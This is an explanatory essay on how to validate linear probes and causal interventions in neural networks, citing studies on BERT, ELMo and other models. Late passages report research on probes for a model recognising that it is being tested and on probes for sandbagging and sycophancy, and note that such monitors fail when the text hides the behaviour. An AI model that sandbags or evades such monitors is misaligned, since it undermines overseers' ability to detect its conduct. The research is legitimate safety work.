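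A high control score therefore shows only that a probe could have memorised the real tags. Control tasks remain a standard baseline, and Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. That claim is slightly too strong, because high selectivity makes a memorised word list an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still be detecting another property that correlates with the labels.

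### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose Alice has activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. This is 0.15 bits when p is 0.9 and 3.3 bits when p is 0.1. But Bob starts without a trained probe, so the total must include the bits needed to give him one.

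In the version called the online code, Alice never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first block of t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

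L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the labels in the next one. A simple regularity shows up after a few examples and makes every later block cheap. A list of random tags stays expensive, because the probe cannot predict the tag of a word it has not yet seen.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a probe that had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word embeddings, vectors that depend on the word but not on the sentence around it.

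| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, because "walk" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never changes. Code length gives the sensible result, with the random tags taking 75% more bits, whereas accuracy alone would suggest that word embeddings represent random tags better than parts of speech. Across ten probe settings, this comparison came out wrong eight times using accuracy and never using code length. A second type of code, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results.

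For parts of speech, ELMo's layer 2 has higher selectivity than layer 1, but layer 1 has a shorter code, so the two measures rank the layers differently. Layer 2 is more selective because the probe does worse there on random tags, not because it does better on real ones. Code length is therefore the better guide to how easily a probe can extract parts of speech.

### Could a decoder find objects in the retina?

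Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the distinction between a probe that reads the network and one that learns the task. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activations R reduces uncertainty about a property T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about T in bits before one sees the activations R, and H(T | R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. No probe can have an average cross-entropy below H(T | R), so subtracting a probe's cross-entropy from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. For example, if T has two equally common values, H(T) is 1 bit. If a probe has a cross-entropy of 0.4 bits, the activations carry at least 0.6 bits about T. A better probe with a cross-entropy of 0.1 bits raises the bound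 to 0.9 bits. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex.

The trouble is that an ideal probe would reveal nothing about the network. The network computes R from the sentence S, so R can carry no more information about T than S does, just as the last layer of ResNet-50 held no more about the category than the pixels. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality:

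I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S)

Pimentel and colleagues argue that an unlimited probe would find as much grammar in the raw text as in any layer of BERT, a widely studied language model. Two different sentences practically never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could reconstruct a sentence from its vectors.

The same argument applies to vision. Retinal activity carries all the visual information that the brain uses to recognise a chair, so a decoder with unlimited capacity and training data could detect the chair from that activity. This would not show that the retina recognises objects, because the decoder would be doing the processing that the visual cortex normally does.

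Pimentel and colleagues instead ask how much information a network's vectors add to a baseline that keeps each word's identity but discards its context. For parts of speech, they estimated that BERT carried more information than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For the grammatical relation between two words, they estimated that BERT carried more in every language, but by at most 12%. A probe can get most of what it needs to identify parts of speech from the word alone, which is why a memorised list can do so well.

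A network can only make the information in its input easier to extract, so the natural control is to train the same kind of probe on the input. Alain and Bengio included this control for ResNet-50 by starting their curve with a probe on the pixels.

### Networks with random weights

A probe can be more accurate on a network's activations than on its input for reasons other than training. For example, the edge filters that made orientation linearly decodable for Kamitani and Tong were not trained.

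Untrained hidden units can let a linear probe decode a feature that it can't decode from the input. For example, suppose the inputs a and b are each +1 or −1. No linear probe on a and b can decode whether they have the same sign. But if two hidden units compute ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear probe on these units can separate the two cases with a threshold at 1. A layer of a few dozen ReLU units with random weights would almost certainly let a linear probe do the same.

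Voita and Titov tested how much an untrained network contributes in practice. They kept ELMo's trained word embeddings but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. They then trained probes on several language tasks, with these accuracies at the first layer above the embeddings:

| Task | Embeddings only | Random layer | Trained layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3% | 95.7% | 97.8% |
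| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.9% | 90.3% | 94.0% |
| Role of a phrase, such as who did something | 81.1% | 84.4% | 91.9% |
| Type of phrase, such as noun phrase | 75.9% | 77.6% | 86.4% |

Random layers help because they still mix information from neighbouring words into each vector, and the probe can learn to use it. On parts of speech, the random layer gained 4.4 points over the embeddings, and the trained layer gained 6.5. On types of phrase, the gains were 1.7 and 10.5 points. The trained layer's 97.8% on parts of speech is therefore weaker evidence of learning than its 86.4% on types of phrase.

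### A dead salmon and 20 random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels that significantly predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of tests. If 50,000 voxels contain only noise and researchers test each one at p < 0.001, about 50 will pass by chance.

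*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result with a language model. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT model with random weights and averaged the activation vectors over each sentence. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with the review's sentiment, and a simple probe predicted whether the review was positive better than chance.

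The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs, so every significant voxel was a false positive. A random network does carry information about the sentence, because it computes its activations from the words, and some words are more common in positive reviews. A probe can therefore decode sentiment correctly from a random network, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network had learned anything about sentiment.

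To rule out this mistake, Méloux and colleagues run the same probing procedure on the trained network and on B copies with random weights, much as the randomisation tests for saliency maps do. If k of the random networks match or beat the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

If training made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to have any rank among all B + 1 networks, so it would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1). This is the p-value when k is 0.

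With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If one random network matches the trained one, the p-value rises to 2/21, or about 0.095. A researcher who tests 12 layers and applies a Bonferroni correction needs a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or 1/240, on any one layer, which requires at least 239 random networks.

Méloux and colleagues used 20 randomly reinitialised networks for comparison. They trained linear probes for sentiment at each layer of the trained BERT, using 1,000 sentences. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those for the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because the test is weak with so few random networks and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. A larger experiment might have found a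 difference.

BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks on parts of speech, but its other layers did not. Méloux and colleagues also probed Pythia-160m, a small language model, for the latitude and longitude of places, given their names. The word embeddings alone predicted location better than chance, but the final layers of the trained network did significantly better than layers with random weights on top of the same embeddings, so the test can confirm findings as well as overturn them.

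The comparison shows different things depending on which weights the researcher randomises. Randomising all of them tests whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained embeddings and randomising only the later layers, as in the experiments on ELMo and place names, tests whether training those layers added anything.

### Properties that go together

A probe can pass all of these tests and still respond to the wrong property. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, gives a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it criticises it, and let N be the same for the food. The example uses two scores, s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N.

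| Service (T) | Food (N) | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every review that praises the service above every review that criticises it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But s₂ changes with the food even when the service stays the same. Klein calls a property like N a nuisance.

Klein trained many probes on two language models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, to see how often this happens. In the training data, the target and the nuisance matched 90% of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of texts that differed only in the nuisance. In the restaurant reviews, for example, people had rewritten the comments about the food and left those about the service unchanged.

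On one model, the best probe for service had an AUROC of 0.966. Changing the food comments moved the service scores of statistically equivalent probes by 54% to 83% of the average gap between good and bad service. In biographies of surgeons and nurses, changing the person's gender moved the occupation score by 9% to 42% of the corresponding gap. Replacing neutral words with synonyms had little effect, so the scores were not simply sensitive to any edit.

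These sensitivities came mainly from the probes' own training data. In product reviews, the use of words like "I" and "my" is almost unrelated to sentiment. Yet when Klein made the two agree in 90% of the training reviews, adding or removing the first person typically moved the sentiment score by 12% to 17% of the gap. When the target and the nuisance were unrelated in the training data, the effect mostly disappeared, although some sensitivity to food remained in the restaurant reviews.

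The first remedy is therefore to balance the training data. When that isn't possible, a researcher can choose the probe that does best on examples where the target and the nuisance disagree. For the service probe, this reduced the effect of the food comments from 69% to 54% of the gap and lowered AUROC by 0.012. Removing the nuisance's direction from the activations before training reduced the effect to 34%. All these remedies require someone to think of the nuisance and label it, so a probe may still depend on a property that nobody has tested.

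### The wording of the prompts

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines attempts to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers take the average activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. The difference is a direction in activation space, and they measure how well it separates other prompts of the two kinds. Some have compared this score across models to see whether it rises with model size.

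Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs with identical task text. In four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. A correlation based on only four models is unreliable, but repeating the analysis on separate halves of the test items gave similar slopes for the same wording. Positive and negative correlations also appeared in two other model families.

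Two directions built from the same wording but different task items were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction. Two built from different wordings had a similarity of 0.37. Adding more test items won't remove this dependence on wording. Noël estimates that a sound comparison needs about nine wordings, even if models differ as much as the published results suggest. For probes in general, it also helps to test on wordings not used in training, because random splits put the same templates in both the training and test sets.

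The test set had a separate flaw. Its "test" items were artificial multiple-choice questions, and its "ordinary use" items were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words, with no access to any language model, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993 by using words such as "choice".

As a further control, Noël randomly flipped the labels used to define the direction. The resulting directions reached 70% to 116% of the scores that Manek published in 2026. This is partly because the published score is the highest over all layers, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to score well. These scores are therefore poor evidence that language models can represent being tested, although the results do not rule it out.

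A classifier trained only on the text is a useful baseline whenever the two sets of examples come from different sources. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies this baseline to probes that test whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. If the comparison questions are newer, the probe can succeed by detecting differences in topic or style. The cleanest solution is to split one pool of questions at random and include only half of them in the model's training data. Another is to commission new questions that match the old ones in difficulty, number of steps and size of the answers.

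Braun also warns that a baseline is itself an estimate. One of Braun's tests seemed to detect contamination (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 after Braun accounted for the baseline's uncertainty. Selectivity has the same problem, because a single run of a control task gives a noisy number, and subtracting it adds that noise to the result.

### Position and leaked text

The best control task depends on which shortcut is available to the probe. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activation vectors from a language model's written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. A linear probe predicted from the copied vector whether the answer would be correct, with an average AUROC of 0.836 across 25 tasks in Llama 3.1 8B.

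Vectors from early in the reasoning produced the correct answer more often than later ones, so the probe might only have been detecting position. Mehrafarin and Konstas ran two controls. In the first, all vectors at the same position shared one random label, and a probe reached an AUROC of 0.615. In the second, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserved the success rate at each position but removed any link between the labels and individual vectors. The AUROC was 0.552. Position alone therefore explains little of the original result. They also kept all vectors from one question together when they split the data, because vectors from the same piece of reasoning resemble each other.

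Probes for bad behaviour have a more obvious shortcut, because the text often states what the model is doing. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examined probes for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. Removing text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

They also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models, the probes' AUROC fell from 0.74 in the unfiltered tests to 0.58 for bias, and from 0.89 to 0.51 for sandbagging. The special training may have caused some of the drop by changing how the models represent the behaviour. But 0.51 is almost exactly chance, so the sandbagging probe was useless when the text didn't reveal the behaviour.

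If a probe depends on an instruction in the prompt, an accurate token-level saliency map could highlight the same instruction, and so could anyone who read the prompt. The probe adds information only if it still works after that instruction is removed.

### An order for the controls

A researcher can apply these controls in the order below, starting with the easiest and most basic. A probe that passes all of them still doesn't show that the network uses the property.

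| Step | Control | Conclusion if the result holds up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hold out whole groups, such as all examples from one patient, question or prompt template | The probe works beyond the examples and templates in its training data |
| 2 | Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of layer | Chance and the search for the best layer do not explain the score |
| 3 | Run a control task built around the likely shortcut, or compare description lengths | Memorised words or positions do not explain the score |
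| 4 | Train the same kind of probe on the input | The network makes the property easier to decode |
| 5 | Repeat the probe on many networks with random weights | Training contributed to this, beyond the architecture |
| 6 | Balance or edit known nuisances, vary the wording, and try a simple classifier on the text alone | The probe responds to the property and not to the alternatives tested |
| 7 | Remove any text that states the answer | The probe can detect the property when the text does not reveal it |

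## Does the network use what the probe finds?

Researchers test whether a network uses a decodable property by removing or changing that property inside the network. They may not notice when a removal fails, and it can also destroy other information, so its result needs as much checking as the probe's. Brain researchers can rarely remove information, so they have had to ask how much decoding alone can show.

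### The decoder's dictum

Many brain-imaging studies assume that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the decoder's dictum and argue that it is false. By "represents" they mean that the pattern carries the information and plays a role in the brain because it carries that information. Their "represented" is therefore close to "used" and much stronger than "encoded".

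They found the dictum in influential papers but rarely saw anyone defend it, so they reconstructed the argument for it:

1. Successful decoding shows that the activity patterns carry information about the experimental conditions.
2. If the brain stores information in the joint activity of many neurons, some procedure must be able to decode it.
3. A pattern represents something if it carries information about it in a format that the rest of the brain can use.
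4. A linear classifier resembles the brain's own decoding, because a neuron can also compute a weighted sum of its inputs.
5. Linear decoding is therefore good evidence that the pattern represents the information.

The weak point is the step from 4 to 5. A neuron could compute the classifier's weighted sum, but that doesn't mean any neuron does. Researchers already reject the dictum for nonlinear classifiers, which can extract information that the brain could not. Ritchie and colleagues argue that linear classifiers have the same fault, because they use any difference between the conditions. Their main example is orientation decoding in V1, where the decoder may be using the edges of the picture even though V1 contains cells tuned to orientation.

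Trusting only the regions where decoding works best doesn't make the dictum reliable, because accuracy ranks regions badly. One fMRI study decoded the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 but only 65% from V5/MT+, an area that specialises in motion. Most cells in V5/MT+ respond to direction, compared with fewer than half in V1. Both areas contain motion-sensitive cells, so this example doesn't show that decoding finds information where there is none. Poor decoding isn't evidence that information is absent, either. In macaques, recordings from single neurons show that certain face areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode identity from fMRI scans of those areas.

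A stronger defence links decoding to behaviour. Williams and colleagues (2007) could decode the category of a shape from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, which lies further along the visual pathway. Decoding from the lateral occipital cortex worked only on trials where people answered correctly, while decoding from the early areas worked equally well when they were wrong. This suggests that the information in the early areas did not determine the answer. Ritchie and colleagues accept this as valuable evidence but not as proof, because a region can carry information that the brain doesn't use but that correlates with information it does use.

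Ritchie and colleagues prefer to test whether the arrangement of activity patterns predicts behaviour in detail. In two studies, for example, people categorised objects faster when the brain's response lay further from the decoder's boundary. They don't claim that such results settle what a region represents. Their case against the dictum is convincing if "strong evidence" means evidence that needs no other support, but decoding can still be useful evidence when combined with other methods.

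### Properties the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a certain property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose the answer. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on equally many pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether the subject or the object of a sentence was singular or plural.

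These are the probe accuracies for a network that reads a sentence in both directions and averages its activations over the words. Guessing would give 50%.

| Property | Varied during training | Constant during training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Keeping the property constant made almost no difference. The words that revealed the property in the test sentences did not appear in the probe's training sentences, so the probe could not have memorised them. However, the probe had a hidden layer of 200 units, so the results show that the properties were encoded but not that they were linearly decodable.

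Much of the information came from pretrained word embeddings. With random initial embeddings, the probe's accuracy for tense fell to 63.8% when tense varied and 63.1% when it didn't. Both were still above chance. Ravichander and colleagues used an artificial task to show that a network can encode an irrelevant property without pretraining. They trained networks to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. A probe could tell whether a string contained c with accuracy well above chance. Accuracy was lower for networks with fewer hidden units, which had less room for irrelevant information.

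A property that a network didn't need during training may still affect its output. For example, a network trained only on past-tense sentences might answer differently when given one in the present tense. Testing whether it does requires an intervention.

### Removing grammar from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed grammatical properties from BERT's activations and measured how well the model could still predict words. They used a procedure called iterative nullspace projection:

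1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the activation vector h.
2. Scale the probe's weight vector to length 1, call it ŵ, and replace h with h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe is useless.
3. Train a new probe on h′. If it finds another informative direction, remove that one too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common label.

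For a property with many labels, each round removes one direction per label. Removing part-of-speech information, with 12 labels, took 22 rounds and removed 264 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors.

Any large change to the activations could lower the model's accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. The table shows results for BERT's last layer when the input included the word it had to predict. With nothing removed, BERT predicted the word correctly 94% of the time.

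| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name, such as person or place | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
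| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could identify phrase boundaries about as accurately as some of the other properties, but removing the boundary information did not reduce the model's accuracy. Removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 4. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (p = 0.871), though six properties are too few to detect any but a very strong correlation.

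When BERT had to guess a hidden word from its context, removing information about the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%. Accuracy fell most on small grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In place of "and", "of" and "a", the model produced words such as "rotate", "say" and "final". This makes sense because there are few conjunctions, so knowing that the hidden word is one nearly gives the answer.

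As another control, Elazar and colleagues gave the model the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its word-prediction step. If the labels restore accuracy, the loss of that property can explain the drop. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy returned to 97%, slightly above the original because of the extra training. For grammatical relations, it reached only 74%, so the removal must have destroyed something else.

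### Damage to other information

The earlier example with x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d shows how iterative projection can destroy more than it should. Suppose the signal s is +1 or −1 and the disturbance d is normally distributed with variance 1. Removing the best probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves both coordinates equal to s/2 + d, from which a new probe can still recover s 69% of the time. Removing the new probe's direction leaves (0, 0). This erases d along with s, so a network that used only d would fail as badly as one that used s.

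Mean projection avoids this by removing the direction along which the labels' average activation vectors differ. Here the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so one step removes the signal x₁ and leaves only the disturbance, (0, d).

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. Iterative projection removed 240 to 779 directions, and mean projection removed 12 to 45. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

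| Property removed | Iterative projection | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | Random directions, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

For two of the three properties, iterative projection did less damage than removing random directions, so it gave no evidence that BERT used those properties. Mean projection did more damage than removing random directions every time. When the researchers supplied the correct labels, accuracy recovered to about 97% for all three properties. LEACE, a related method that provably removes everything a linear probe could decode, gave similar results with somewhat smaller losses.

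These results support the original conclusion that BERT uses grammar when it predicts words, but the effects are much smaller. Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 points in the 2020 study and by 15 with mean projection. Most of the original drop probably came from removing other information along with the grammar.

A removal therefore has to erase every trace of the property and leave everything else intact. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores interventions on both and combines the scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An intervention that removes a property completely (1.0) but preserves little else (0.2) gets 2 × 1.0 × 0.2/1.2 = 0.33, and one that does nothing gets zero.

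### Selective units

The simplest removal method sets individual units to zero. *Much Easier Said Than Done* did this in four image classifiers, AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101. Linear probes identify the most selective units, those that respond much more to one category than to others, as the most important for the network. However, removing these units reduced performance only slightly, and only in some cases. Selectivity combined with a unit's average activity better predicted the damage.

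The effect of removing a unit depends on how active the unit is, not just how selective it is. Suppose two units each have a weight of 1 in the dog score. The first outputs 0.1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, so it identifies dogs perfectly, but removing it never changes the score by more than 0.1. The second outputs 5 for dogs and 4 for other animals, so it is less selective, but removing it changes the score for any animal by at least 4.

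### Refitting the probe

Removing a probe's direction can also have little effect because the layer still contains the property. Suppose a layer holds two copies of a property y, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), and a new probe can read y from the second copy. The network's output changes only if the network uses the first copy. Either way, the researcher has not tested whether the network needs y.

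In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) checked how often this happens by training a new probe after each removal. The experiment used five kinds of small network, each with four layers of 128 activations, and three tasks. The tasks were to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones so far, the combined result of a series of permutations of three objects, and the nesting depth of brackets. Jiang trained each kind of network four times on each task, for 60 runs in all.

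After the probe's direction was removed, a new probe scored within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 runs. The networks' own accuracy fell by at most 4.9% on the bit and permutation tasks. On the bracket task it could fall by almost a third, even though a new probe could still recover the depth perfectly. Neither result shows whether the network depends on the property, because removing the direction did not remove the property.

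Jiang then used iterative projection to remove up to 100 directions. On the bit and permutation tasks, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Removing the same number of random directions lowered it by at most 4%. On the bit task, the larger pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M lost 71% and 89% when Jiang removed 256 of 768 directions, compared with 2% and 1% for random directions. Properties that had seemed unimportant when Jiang removed one direction lay in directions that the networks needed.

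These results call for caution because the probed property was the answer that the networks had learned to give, so they were bound to depend on it somewhere. The removals were also often incomplete. Only three of the 15 combinations had new probes that fell to chance in every run before the limit of 100 directions. One kind of recurrent network lost 96.5% of its accuracy above chance on the bit task, but a new probe could still read the answer correctly 86% of the time, so by Jiang's own test the property had not been removed. The loss shows that the network needed the removed directions, but it doesn't show that the network failed because the answer was no longer decodable.

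In one run, after 23 directions were removed, a new probe was right 51% of the time, close to chance, yet the network performed as well as before. The network may still have encoded the answer in a form that no linear probe could detect.

### Probes that point the wrong way

A probe can be accurate even though its direction has little to do with what the network uses. Suppose one activation, h₁, carries the property and has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8 with the label. Another activation, h₂, is irrelevant. Its variance is only 0.0001, and by chance its covariance with the label in the training set is 0.001. This gives a correlation of about 0.1, and chance correlations of that size are common with 100 examples.

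If h₁ and h₂ are uncorrelated, a least-squares probe gives each one a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its variance. The weights are 0.8 for h₁ and 10 for h₂. The large weight on h₂ barely harms predictions because h₂ varies so little. But the probe's direction lies almost entirely along h₂, so removing that direction leaves over 99% of h₁ in place.

Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, adds a constant to each variance before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the weights become 0.73 and 0.01, and removing the probe's direction now removes nearly all of h₁. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) identifies this kind of sampling noise as the reason interventions along an unregularised probe's direction can fail even when the probe decodes the property. Ridge probes largely avoided the problem when the researchers used interventions to choose among them.

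### Repair by later layers

Later layers can restore a property that a researcher has removed. Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from a single layer of BERT and probed the layers above it. When the model could see the word and the removal was in one of the first seven layers, probe accuracy in later layers was only 6 to 13 points below normal. Projection removes only what a linear probe can decode, so later layers, which are nonlinear, can use the information that remains to make the property linearly decodable again.

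The model did not always recover the removed information. When the researchers hid the word and removed part-of-speech information from the second layer, probes on the later layers scored 33% to 42%, not far above the 32% that always guessing the most common label would score.

Networks can also compensate without restoring the property, an effect known as self-repair. Suppose the output is the larger of two activations, h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0.9. Setting h₁ to zero lowers the output only from 1 to 0.9, because h₂ is now the larger. From this small change, someone might conclude that h₁ hardly mattered, although it determined the original output.

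### What a gradient says about use

The gradient behind a saliency map is more relevant to use than a probe is, because it measures how the output responds to a change. It can even predict the effect of a removal. If S is the output and the researcher removes the direction ŵ from h, the output changes by approximately

−(h·ŵ)(∇S(h)·ŵ)

The first factor is how far the activation vector extends along the probe's direction, and the second is the concept sensitivity that TCAV measures. The formula is exact if S is a weighted sum of the activations.

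In other networks, the formula can overestimate or underestimate the effect of a removal, because a gradient describes only small changes near one input. In the self-repair example, the gradient is (1, 0), so the formula predicts that removing h₁ will lower the output by 1, but the output drops by only 0.1. For the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the gradient at x = 2 is zero, so the formula predicts no change, but setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.

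In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) compared gradients, a probe and removals in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions falsely and applied a truth probe to its activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked these directions, called features, by how closely they aligned with the probe's weights and by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

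The two rankings shared only 22 of their top 200 features, though chance would give about two. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13% of the model's answers. Removing 16 that only the probe ranked highly changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The probe's own score moved much more when the researchers removed the features that only the probe ranked highly.

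The gradient therefore helped to identify which of the probe's features mattered to the model. The advantage was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of answers, while removing the probe's remaining features changed 8.5%. The remaining features therefore had some effect too, since removing random features changed only 1%. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. In one test of 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four from "False" to "True".

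### Four combinations of decoding and effect

A probe may or may not be able to decode a property at a given point in a network, and intervening there may or may not change the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found all four combinations in one vision transformer that counts squares and rectangles. The network has a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector from which it reads the answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to predict the number of objects from these vectors. They also copied vectors from the network's run on one image into its run on an image with a different count, and recorded whether the answer changed to match the first image's count.

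| Vector | Layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Did copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Early | Low | No |
| Summary | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| Summary | Final | High | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Middle | Weak | Yes |
| Patch with an object | Final | Above 90% | No |

When a property is decodable and the intervention changes the output, as with the summary vector in the final layers, the most likely explanation is that the network uses the property. How likely this is depends on how specific the intervention was. Copying a whole vector also copies everything else in it. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the same problem. To test whether a model uses the number of black stones, which a probe can decode, it hides the vectors of individual stones. This removes all information about those stones, not only their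 contribution to the count. An experiment gives stronger evidence if it removes only the probed property, compares the effect with that of removing random directions, and checks whether supplying the correct labels restores performance.

If removing a decodable property does not change the output, and a new probe can no longer find the property, that is good evidence that the output does not depend on it at that layer. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer are an example, but the result applies only to that layer. Removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy at guessing hidden words. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, but intervening had its largest effect at layer 5.

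If changing a representation affects the network's answer but a linear probe can't decode the property from it, something in the representation matters, though not necessarily the property the researcher had in mind. Huang and Chang took the middle-layer vector of a square in a two-object image and copied it into an image where the same square was alone, and the network answered "two". The vector may have held the count in nonlinear form, or only a partial result that later layers would combine with others. The second possibility fits their tests with three or four objects, where copying such vectors often moved the answer towards the right count without reaching it.

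There is no reason to think a network uses a property at a point where the property cannot be decoded and has no effect. The network may still use it elsewhere, as the counting network did when its summary vector held no count in the early layers. The finding also depends on how reliable the two tests are.

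## What do linear probes miss, and can saliency maps show it?

A linear probe can miss information that a network uses. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on division modulo 97, which has 97 possible answers. Language models normally compute their output scores as weighted sums of the final activations, but this transformer used a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with its own hidden layer. The transformer solved about 95% of unseen problems, while a linear probe trained on the same activations found the answer only about 20% of the time. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so the probe picked up some of the information but missed much of it.

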